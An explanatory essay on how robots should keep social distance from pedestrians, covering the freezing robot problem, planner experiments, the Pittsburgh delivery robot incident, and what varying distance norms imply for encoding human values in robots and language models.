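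A planner that penalises closeness without forbidding it could accept the 20 cm pass, but it also freezes if standing still has a lower total penalty than every available movement.

Poor prediction seems the obvious culprit. A planner that is unsure where people are going has to steer clear of everywhere they might be, and that area grows the further ahead it looks. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that better predictions alone don't solve the problem. If the planner had the exact future path of each of n people, the expected cost of a route would simply be

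c(robot's path, path 1, path 2, …, path n)

where c adds the length of the robot's path to penalties for colliding with anyone. Each additional path fills more of a floor that stays the same size, so the lowest achievable cost rises as the crowd grows. Uncertainty can only raise it further. In the corridor, a planner could predict to the centimetre that the woman would walk down the middle, and the robot would still have nowhere to go.

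### Expecting people to make room

That calculation treats the woman's path as settled before the robot has moved, but people get through crowds by adjusting to each other. If she moved 25 cm to the side, the gap would grow from 20 cm to 45 cm and the robot could pass without breaking the rule. She would still be 50 cm from the wall.

Trautman considers two ways of building this into a planner. One is to assume that people will give way to whatever path the robot takes. He rejects it because it would produce an "obnoxious" robot, and possibly a dangerous one. The other, which he recommends, is to predict everyone's paths together, including the robot's. The planner starts with a separate prediction for each of them. It then reduces the probability of any combination of paths that brings two of them close together, using the factor

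1 − α · exp(−d²/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets how far the effect reaches and α sets its strength. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two are in the same spot, 0.40 when they are h apart and 0.87 at twice that distance. Combinations in which the robot and the woman both stay in the middle of the corridor almost disappear, while those in which each moves over remain likely. The robot then follows its own part of the most probable combination. If the woman keeps to the middle anyway, the planner's observations of her gradually outweigh its expectation that she will move.

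Trautman tested this in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during peak hours, with a robot that drove at up to 0.3 m per second. He counted a run as unsafe if he had to stop the robot because it had come within 1 m of a person or object and a collision seemed imminent. With a non-cooperative planner, 63% of 126 runs were unsafe, compared with 19% of 108 runs with the cooperative planner. The non-cooperative planner often made the robot creep along the walls, where its steering wasn't precise enough. Human operators did better than either planner at every crowd density, so there was usually a way through.

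Trautman designed the cooperative planner and also decided when to stop the robot, so his judgement may have favoured his own method, but only a very large bias would explain the whole difference. Above 0.8 people per square metre, however, both planners nearly always failed.

Cooperation also can't help when a rule requires more space than is available. The robot and the woman together take up 1 m of the 2 m corridor, so the gap between them can't exceed 1 m even if both are right against the walls. A planner with a strict 1.2 m rule would freeze even if she moved as far aside as she could.

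The planner in *Frozone* (2020) instead identifies the pedestrians around whom the robot is likely to freeze, marks out a zone near them and steers the robot away from it. This makes sense in an open square, but in a corridor the robot has no way around the zone.

### Eight controllers and a narrow turn

Newer experiments compare how planners perform in tight spaces and how people judge the result. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) tested eight controllers, the programs that turn a route into wheel movements, on a Jackal robot with a top speed of 0.6 m per second. The eight scenarios, staged in a 4 by 5 m laboratory area, included passing in a hallway, crossing paths and turning into a narrow passage. Each controller ran each scenario five times, for a total of 320 runs, while ten motion-capture cameras tracked the robot and the people.

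Thirty Italian volunteers aged 20 to 40, about three quarters of them men, walked around the robot. They rated its safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight from 1 to 5 without knowing which controller it was using. In all but one scenario, they were to treat the robot like another person and change course only to avoid a collision.

Three of the controllers used the dynamic window approach, which compares the speeds and turning rates the robot could adopt next. Three used predictive control, which plans a series of movements. Each of these methods had one version with no social cost, one with a bell-shaped cost around each person and one with a cost based on the social force model. The other two controllers were the social force model by itself and ORCA, a geometric method of avoiding collisions.

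The robot reached its goal in 278 runs. It hit a person in 7 and a wall or object in 8, ran out of time in 24 and failed for software reasons in 3. The narrow turn was the hardest scenario. The robot had to turn into a passage as one person came out of it, then reach a goal near a second person who was walking around. The table gives the results for this scenario. The gap is the average distance to the nearest person, measured edge to edge, and the overall score is the mean of the four ratings.

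| Controller | Runs that reached the goal | Average gap (m) | Safety | Naturalness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window, no social cost | 100% | 0.36 | 2.60 | 3.10 | 2.70 |
| Dynamic window, bell-shaped cost | 100% | 0.50 | 3.20 | 2.40 | 3.05 |
| Dynamic window, social forces | 20% | 0.83 | 3.62 | 1.00 | 2.38 |
| Predictive, no social cost | 60% | 0.50 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.85 |
| Predictive, bell-shaped cost | 60% | 0.47 | 3.20 | 3.30 | 3.33 |
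| Predictive, social forces | 100% | 0.52 | 3.70 | 3.90 | 3.80 |
| ORCA | 20% | 0.60 | 3.38 | 1.75 | 2.44 |
| Social force model alone | 80% | 0.45 | 3.40 | 3.50 | 3.45 |

The two controllers that kept furthest from people had the lowest overall scores, and each reached the goal only once in five runs. In its four failed runs, the dynamic window controller with social forces stopped at the corner just as the person appeared. Its one success took 54.9 seconds, close to the 60-second limit. These failures may partly explain the large distance it kept from people, because a robot that doesn't get round the corner never comes near the second person.

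In this scenario, the predictive controllers spent much of their time in people's intimate zone, yet two of them had the highest overall scores. Closeness alone doesn't explain those scores, because the plain dynamic window controller came closest of all and scored only 2.70. Adding the bell-shaped cost to that controller widened its average gap by 14 cm, and it still reached the goal every time, in almost the same time. That version was the only controller to succeed in all 40 of its runs across the eight scenarios, so a cost for closeness doesn't have to make a robot freeze.

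The social-force cost worked badly with the dynamic window and well with predictive control. A likely reason is that predictive control plans further ahead, so it can move the robot close to people for a few seconds to get out of the passage. The dynamic window compares only the robot's next speeds, and stopping may have the lowest cost at every step.

Of the eight controllers, those that kept a larger gap in the narrow turn tended to be rated safer (a correlation of 0.49) but less natural (−0.76). Without the controller that stalled at the corner, the correlation with naturalness weakens to −0.41. With so few controllers, these figures are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that people can consider a robot safe and still think it behaves oddly.

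The first crossing scenario shows the same split with more space available. The dynamic window controller with social forces kept the largest average gap (1.20 m) and had the highest safety rating (4.10). But it stuttered, took about twice as long as most of the others and scored 1.30 for naturalness. Safety ratings also tended to rise with distance in the passing scenario.

Distance can still matter in tight spaces. In "Mixed", a room with three people, the dynamic window controller with social forces had the best overall score, 3.70, with an average gap of 53 cm. The other two dynamic window controllers averaged about 24 cm and scored 2.3. The social force model by itself kept the largest gap, 78 cm, but reached the goal in only two of five runs and had the lowest score, 2.04.

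All these rankings are uncertain. One success in five runs is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 72%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Trepella and colleagues found only one significant difference in the ratings: people found the dynamic window controller with social forces less natural in the narrow turn than two of the predictive controllers. The volunteers were also fairly young and mostly had some familiarity with robots, so older people or newcomers might have been less relaxed about a robot half a metre away.

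### Which measurements matched people's opinions

Collecting such ratings takes time and money, so engineers would like to predict them from measurements. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) compared 11 common measurements with the opinions of 70 people from Italy, Spain and France. They recorded the robot in the same eight scenarios, with three controller settings in each, and showed participants the 24 runs as overhead animations. Participants rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was and how well it anticipated people's movements.

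Distance from people matched their opinions of the robot best. The average distance to the nearest person and the time the robot spent in some of Hall's zones correlated with ratings for unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight. The robot's average speed correlated only with foresight. The researchers expected smoothness ratings to match the total amount of turning, but they matched only the time taken to reach the goal. Path length and social work, a quantity some planners try to minimise, were poor guides to opinion.

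The researchers also sorted the 24 runs into two groups twice, once by the ratings and once by the measurements, and scored how well the groupings agreed. On their index, 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Using all 11 measurements gave −0.04. The highest score, 0.54, came from using only speed, social work per second, average distance, and time in the intimate and personal zones. But this was the best of 2,047 combinations tried on 24 runs, so luck probably raised the score. The researchers would have to test the same combination on new runs to find out by how much.

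The strong overall link between distance and opinion seems to conflict with the result from the narrow turn, where the controllers that kept the largest gaps were the least popular. One reason may be that the survey participants only watched animations, which show distances clearly but not how it feels to share a corridor with the robot, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. They also designed the three settings to range from less to more considerate, so the runs with more distance may have been better in other ways too. Pooling all eight scenarios could also hide a different pattern in the tightest one. Distance is probably a decent guide to opinion only where there is room to spare.

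Reporting the time to the goal alongside the distance from people would identify most robots that freeze. In the narrow turn, the controller that stalled succeeded only once, and in that run it took more than three times as long as a controller that combined the same social cost with predictive control. But neither measurement would identify a robot that waits in the wrong place, because it can stay far from everyone and still reach its goal on time.

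### Delivery robots on the pavement

On 21 October 2019, a knee-high Starship Technologies delivery robot was waiting on a kerb ramp, the short slope between the road and the pavement, beside Forbes Avenue in Pittsburgh. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing the four-lane road towards it. In an essay excerpted by NCDJ (2019), she writes that the robot didn't move as the walk signal was ending, and that she was still in the street when the traffic light turned green. She climbed the kerb beside the ramp to reach the pavement, which gives a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway up.

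The University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of the robots less than two hours after Ackerman described the incident on Twitter, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Starship apologised and blamed a mapping error at that crossing, as its robots were meant to wait behind the ramp. After reviewing the robot's video, the company issued a second statement, saying that Ackerman had been able to travel past the robot "without stopping". The Pitt News' *Food robot testing has resumed* reports that this statement did not include an apology.

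Both accounts could be true, because someone can steer round a robot and over a kerb without stopping. In its second statement, Starship also didn't address her complaint that the robot occupied the ramp she needed.

Starship changed its maps to leave more room at the crossing and said it would review other crossings on the campus. Martines (2019) reports in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* that the robots returned on 25 October, and the university had people supervise the new tests. It declared the service operational the following January, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

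A distance rule could have helped Ackerman only if it had made the robot back away as she approached. The robot was already in the wrong place while she was still across the road, even though it was well outside her personal space. To avoid this, a planner needs to represent what a kerb ramp is for. Starship handled this through its map.

Changing the map of one crossing would not have prevented every such problem. Heather Tomko, another wheelchair user at the university, told The Pitt News that she had been unable to pass a robot in the middle of the pavement earlier the same day. The Spoon mentions a third wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, who said a robot had blocked her on a pavement that month. The Failure First blog post *sidewalk robots vs people who need sidewalks* lists a September 2025 case in West Hollywood, but is inconsistent about whether the person used a mobility scooter or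 a wheelchair.

A robot can also cause trouble by stopping for someone. Girma (2020) describes stopping and turning around while walking with her guide dog, Mylo. A delivery robot halted about a foot from the dog's nose. She hoped it would detect a pedestrian and roll away, but it did not move. A program that counted collisions would have recorded a success, even though the robot left Girma to resolve the standoff.

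*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) examined similar trouble in six hours of video of cleaning robots at a large European airport. When a robot stopped suddenly, people nearby sometimes stopped too, then couldn't tell whether to go first or wait for it. The robots also didn't account for who was walking together or what people were using a place for. The researchers deliberately looked for such problems, so their recordings can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

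Brown and colleagues also review fieldwork on commercial delivery robots in Europe, the United States and South Korea. Observers repeatedly found that bystanders did much of the adjusting, by clearing a path or changing course. In Tallinn, passers-by freed robots that were stuck in the snow. The robots rely on this unpaid help, although companies may describe them as fully autonomous.

A cooperative planner also relies on pedestrians to move aside, and most can easily move 25 cm. A wheelchair user coming off a road often can't, because the ramp may be the only step-free way onto the pavement. Engineers could program a robot to expect less movement from people with wheelchairs or guide dogs, if it could recognise them reliably. At a crossing, it is simpler to have the robot always wait away from the ramp.

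## What a distance rule shows about programming human values

Engineers have a unit for distance, decades of measurements and formulas that fit on one line, yet they still disagree about how close a robot should come to a stranger. This might suggest that nobody could program a machine to respect anything more complicated, such as dignity or fairness. The argument goes like this:

1. Distance is among the simplest social norms, because anyone can measure it in metres.
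2. No single distance suits all people, places and robots.
3. Richer values are harder to measure and vary at least as much.
4. Therefore fixed rules will not capture those values.

### Testing the premises

Distance is easy to measure, but measurements alone don't establish a norm. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or avoid something in a particular context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it. Queueing for coffee is a norm, whereas putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands that others do it. By this definition, the 42-country survey measured preferences and tracked trajectories record what people do, but neither shows how strongly people object when someone comes too close.

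A single distance can suit everyone unless space is short or the robot has to approach people. In an open square, a robot could pass everybody at 2 m, and few would complain that it stayed too far away. But it would seem odd holding a conversation at that distance, and in a corridor 2 m wide it couldn't pass anyone without coming closer.

Richer values are surely harder to measure than distance, since fairness has no unit. But the variation in distance norms is not evidence that richer values vary at least as much. Conventions can differ freely when a society works equally well with any of them. People in Michigan tend to pass on the right and people in Singapore on the left, and either convention works, whereas a society that permitted killing at will would fall apart. The norms that vary most may therefore be those with the least at stake, and personal space is more like the choice of passing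 side than the ban on killing. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to different cultures, holds that most values legitimately compete, except for a few broadly shared ones concerning safety and human welfare. If that is right, many values do vary at least as much as distance norms, but some of the most important ones do not.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as a fixed rule. "Stay 1 m away" is one, but so is "back off if the person steps away", which produces different distances with different people. To exclude conditional rules like this, the argument would have to show that nobody can list the relevant conditions in advance. Malle and colleagues have some preliminary evidence for this. They asked people what one should do in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people named applied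 to only one scene. A complete list would therefore be very long. But people who are asked about a jogging path probably mention what is special about it and leave out general rules, such as not hitting anyone.

### One value, many customs

A more serious objection is that the argument confuses customs with values. People in two countries may keep different distances for the same reason, to avoid frightening or crowding each other. The philosopher James Rachels makes the general case in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* (1999). He retells Herodotus's story about the Persian king Darius, who asked some Greeks how much money they would take to eat their dead fathers' bodies. The Greeks were shocked. Darius then asked the Callatians, who did eat their dead fathers, how much they would take to burn the bodies, and they were horrified.

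Rachels argues that some people are mistaken to conclude from such stories that right and wrong are only matters of opinion, because evidence about what people believe doesn't establish what is true. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat, but their disagreement with others doesn't mean that the earth has no particular shape.

He also thinks that cultures disagree less than they seem to. Suppose people refuse to eat cows because they believe a cow may house the soul of someone's grandmother. Beef eaters also think it wrong to eat a grandmother, so the two groups share that value but differ in what they believe about cows. Customs depend on values, beliefs and physical circumstances, so a difference in any of these can produce a different custom.

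Personal space fits this account fairly well. Preferred distances grew by about half during the pandemic, probably because people had learned that a stranger's breath could make them ill, not because they had changed their minds about whether crowding others is acceptable. In a packed lift, people put up with almost no distance because the circumstances are different.

Distances alone can't prove that the underlying values are the same, however. Suppose a woman in conversation chooses the distance d that minimises

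v · r / d + c · d

where r is how threatening closeness seems to her, v is how much she minds feeling threatened, and c is the cost of talking across a gap. Her best distance is √(v · r / c). Doubling r, which is a belief, moves her exactly as far as doubling v, which is a value. An engineer who sees only where she stands can't tell which has changed. People may also share several values and weigh them differently. Judging by the complaints Hall recorded, perhaps Arabs and Americans both disliked being crowded and disliked coldness, but the Arabs minded coldness more. That would be a real difference in values, though a milder one than the distances suggest.

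An engineer might be able to give a robot the shared value directly, and some definitions in the field already suggest this approach. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) requires a socially aware robot to minimise disturbance and discomfort, without specifying a distance or requiring the robot to move as a person would. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) offers a technical version of the idea. Its framework separates an abstract norm from its meaning in a concrete setting, so engineers can reuse the norm in other places and for other kinds of agent. For example, the norm "don't crowd people" could have different meanings in a hospital corridor and on a pavement.

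This moves the variation into the meanings but doesn't remove it. Someone still has to specify what counts as crowding in the hospital, and the planner has to estimate it before the robot moves. The robot could watch for people flinching or stepping back, but it would see this only after its mistake, and some people quietly put up with a robot without showing discomfort. A robot whose only aim was to avoid frightening people could succeed by never leaving its charging station, so the engineer would still have to weigh the value against the robot's errand, as with the weight λ on social costs.

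Even so, stating the value lets the engineer discover that a distance is wrong. If people keep flinching at a distance that survey respondents called comfortable, the engineer should change the distance. Without the stated value, the engineer would have no reason to treat the flinching as a sign of error.

### What people do and what they should do

A robot that learns from people's behaviour learns their customs, good or bad. Rachels points out that if right and wrong depended only on local custom, a South African who wondered in 1975 whether apartheid was right would only have had to check whether it conformed to his society's code. The definition of a norm as something people both follow and demand doesn't exclude bad customs, because supporters of segregation both followed it and demanded it.

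Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* defines morality as objective norms that may conflict with a society's own and may not appear in any population's behaviour. If such norms exist, an engineer can't count on finding them in any number of recordings. Philosophers disagree about whether they exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* describes formidable objections to every attempt at a single, universally binding set of principles, and the reply from critics of relativism that superficial differences often hide agreement. An engineer can make progress without settling this by applying Rachels's test of whether a practice promotes or hinders the welfare of the people it affects. Passing on the left does no harm where everyone expects it, but avoiding certain people harms them.

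Suppose pedestrians in some city left 60 cm when they passed most people and 90 cm when they passed members of a group they disliked. A robot that imitated them would repeat the slight. By the usual measurements, it would appear more polite to the disliked group, because it would spend less time in their personal space than in anyone else's.

Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, warn about this kind of imitation, although their most detailed example comes from rules that engineers wrote. They analyse an earlier model that sets a comfort zone for each person based on gender, distance and familiarity with the robot. The rules never allow the nearer of two zones for women. The model learns from people's reactions, but this changes only the familiarity part, so the robot would never come close to a woman however often women welcomed it. A guide robot using this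 model might lose contact with the women it was guiding. Hurtado and colleagues also criticise the developers of another navigation system for excluding women from its real-world tests.

The proposed remedy, called relearning, starts after the robot has gone into service. The robot logs its movements, its sensor readings and its distance from people. A clustering program groups similar behaviour in the log, and the software calculates how strongly each group is associated with a protected characteristic, such as age, gender or race. If the association exceeds a chosen threshold, the system raises an alarm or subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the robot trains again with the lower reward.

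Suppose a robot logs 1,000 passes, 500 past women and 500 past men, and the program finds a cluster of 400 wide passes, 300 of them past women. The robot gave women a wide pass 60% of the time and men only 20%. A penalty on that association would give the robot a higher reward for treating women and men alike.

Hurtado and colleagues describe how this could work for cleaning, guide and hospital robots, but they report no experiment. Measuring the association requires data on people's gender or race, which they acknowledge is rarely available. They suggest that suspicious clusters could trigger further analysis when this data is missing, but a cluster of wide passes might simply be due to a wide hall. Unfair treatment can also be detected in the log only after it has happened to some people, and the robot could avoid the penalty by keeping 90 cm from everybody.

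Someone also has to decide which differences in treatment are justified. Hurtado and colleagues accept a robot that drives more slowly around older people but reject one that changes its speed according to race. Gender is a harder case, because women in the 42-country survey wanted 3.7 cm more room from strangers than men did. If that carried over to robots, a robot would have to keep slightly farther from women than from men to make both equally comfortable. Hurtado and colleagues reject different distances, partly because women's preferences towards people may not apply to robots, and that seems right for such a small difference.

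### Two people in one corridor

Even people with blameless preferences can want incompatible things. Suppose a woman is comfortable with a robot 40 cm away and a man wants 1 m, measured edge to edge. If they stand several metres apart, the robot can keep the right distance from each in turn. Their preferences can conflict when they stand opposite each other with their backs to the walls.

In a corridor 2.5 m wide, two people who are each 25 cm from back to chest and a robot 50 cm wide leave 1.5 m for the two gaps. In a corridor 2.1 m wide, they leave 1.1 m. The table compares four rules, assuming the local custom is 50 cm.

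| Rule | Total gap needed | With 1.5 m to share | With 1.1 m to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger distance for both | 2.0 m | Robot stops | Robot stops |
| Average for both | 1.4 m | Passes 20 to 30 cm too close to the man | Robot stops |
| Local custom for both | 1.0 m | Passes up to 50 cm too close to the man | Passes 40 to 50 cm too close to the man |
| Asking each of them | 1.4 m | Suits both | Someone must accept less |

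Using the larger distance protects whoever is most easily upset, and extra room in passing barely inconveniences the other person. But it lets the most sensitive person set the distance for everyone, which becomes a bigger problem as the crowd grows. If preferences follow a bell curve with the Croatian average and spread, the largest preferred distance would be about 153 cm among ten strangers and about 181 cm among a hundred. These are distances for conversation, so the figures for passing would be smaller, but they would also rise with the size of the crowd.

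Neither person asked for the 70 cm average, though it looks like a fair compromise. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticises a similar habit in AI training, where combining people's judgements into one answer may seem democratic but hides legitimate differences. At 70 cm, the man also loses more than the woman gains, because she was already comfortable at 40 cm. Averaging makes no sense for passing sides, because if one person expects the robot on the left and another on the right, the average is the middle of the corridor.

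Local custom is the best rule for deciding which side to pass people on, because everyone benefits from knowing what to expect. The case for following custom is weaker for distance. A robot can give one person more room without confusing others, and a rule based on custom makes people with unusual preferences do all the adapting. In an airport, it also isn't clear which custom counts as local.

Asking is the only rule that suits both people in the wider corridor. Singamaneni and colleagues list asking for permission to pass as one way a robot can negotiate. The robot should ask "May I come through?" rather than what distance the person prefers, because Hall's American students couldn't name a distance but knew when someone had intruded. But a robot that met 200 people an hour and took three seconds to ask each one would spend ten minutes of every hour asking, and most of those people would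 rather it went round them.

In the narrower corridor, the two preferences exceed the available space by 30 cm. Splitting the shortfall equally leaves the woman 25 cm and the man 85 cm. Reducing both distances by the same percentage leaves her 31 cm and him 79 cm. No survey can determine which split is fairer. The robot could ask one of them to step aside, or wait out of the way until they have finished talking.

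A sensible robot would combine these rules. It would follow custom on which side to pass, keep a generous distance where there is room, and ask when the space is too tight for everyone to be comfortable.

### Teaching a robot norms

A robot can only combine rules in this way if it can tell which norms apply and how much each matters. Malle and colleagues propose scoring how strongly the community demands each norm, from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required). An uncertainty range around each score reflects how consistently people follow the norm. When two norms conflict, the robot should break the one with the weaker demand. They describe an algorithm that also counts a violation as worse the longer it lasts.

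In the narrower corridor, suppose the penalty is 5 for each second the robot is too close to someone and 1 for each second it blocks the way. A two-second pass has a total penalty of 10, while blocking the way for half a minute has a total of 30, so the robot should go through. As with planners that add up discomfort over time, the robot could reduce the penalty further by speeding past, so it would need a separate norm about speed. The method also assumes one community with one set of demands. If the man and the woman come from places that demand different things equally strongly, the penalties don't determine which of them should give way.

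Learning the numbers from observation is difficult, partly because people who obey a prohibition often do nothing a camera could record. A thousand hours of video in which nobody parks on a kerb ramp look much the same whether parking there is forbidden or just unpopular. Observation can also confuse norms with desires. Many people at a beach queue for ice cream and eat it, but only the queuing is a norm. To separate the two, Malle and colleagues suggest looking at whether a behaviour is a burden and how others react when someone doesn't do it. Waiting in line is a nuisance, and people complain when someone pushes in.

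They conclude that observation alone won't be enough. They recommend that engineers build in a starting set of legal, moral and social norms for the robot's role, and that the robot then learn from instruction, from what people do, from their approval or disapproval, and by asking for advice. A delivery robot could be programmed not to wait on kerb ramps, then learn on the street which side people pass on. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, had already noted that human norms are continuously updated, and the jump in preferred distances during the pandemic shows why a robot's norms would need to be too.

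The hybrid is the most practical of these proposals, but it doesn't solve the problem of prejudice. A community that disapproves when a robot treats a minority politely would teach it to stop. To prevent this, the robot would need some built-in norms that it can't unlearn, and someone outside that community might have to choose them.

Malle and Scheutz, in *Learning How to Behave*, add that a morally competent robot needs a moral vocabulary as well as norms. With that vocabulary, a robot that blocks someone's way could apologise or explain why it stopped. This might have spared some of the people at the airport from guessing whether to go ahead of a cleaning robot. The robot would need to use both speech and a display, since some people can't hear and others can't see.

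### Plural values, and where the comparison fails

Language model researchers face the same disagreement among people. Many now aim for pluralistic alignment, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts with training every model on a "Silicon Valley default" set of preferences. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) says this means dropping the usual assumption that each task has one correct answer. It mentions three versions: an Overton model presents the range of reasonable answers, a steerable model adopts the values of a chosen person or group, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as people in the population do.

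Only the steerable version works well for a robot's distance. A chatbot can describe three views of a moral question in one reply, but a robot can stand at only one distance at a time. A distributional robot would pick a distance at random from the population's preferences. Its choices would match those preferences overall, but they would suit individuals less well than the average distance would. With the Croatian spread of 29 cm, its typical error would be about 41 cm, compared with 29 cm if it always used the average.

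The choice between modelling groups and modelling individuals is also different for distance. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals* favours cultural communities as the unit for language models, because a universal target hides differences between populations, while full personalisation often needs a lot of data about each user and works poorly for new ones. For distance, one good observation of where a person stops removes most of the error, so knowing their culture adds little. A person's answer to one moral question may be a much weaker guide to their answers to the next hundred. The case against cultural starting guesses is therefore stronger for distance than for values in general, even without the objection that such guesses stereotype people.

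A robot in a corridor also has to find one path acceptable to both people, whereas a language model can often answer two users separately. The corridor is more comparable to shared decisions, such as what an AI system should recommend to a whole school or hospital. But a robot that comes 20 cm too close can move back within a second, while a patient may not be able to undo a wrong decision about treatment.

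*Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise similar to Rachels's position. Developers would base AI systems on values that recur across many cultures, such as bodily and psychological safety, without assuming that everyone agrees. The paper accepts that some political traditions rank certain values below collective stability, and that when values fundamentally conflict, designers have to make a moral choice that optimisation cannot make for them. Robot planners already do a simple version of this by treating collision avoidance as a hard constraint and giving comfort an adjustable weight. That line is much harder to draw for psychological safety, which shades into ordinary comfort.

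The comparison between distance and other human values is least reliable on the question of who can be wrong. A woman who says that a robot is too close to her is almost certainly right, because the distance is meant to prevent her discomfort. Rachels's distinction between what people believe and what is true hardly matters in that case, but it matters a great deal for fairness, because most people in a city can be mistaken about how to treat a minority. An engineer could use better measurements of people's preferences to improve a robot's distance, but not to determine whether a preference was a prejudice.
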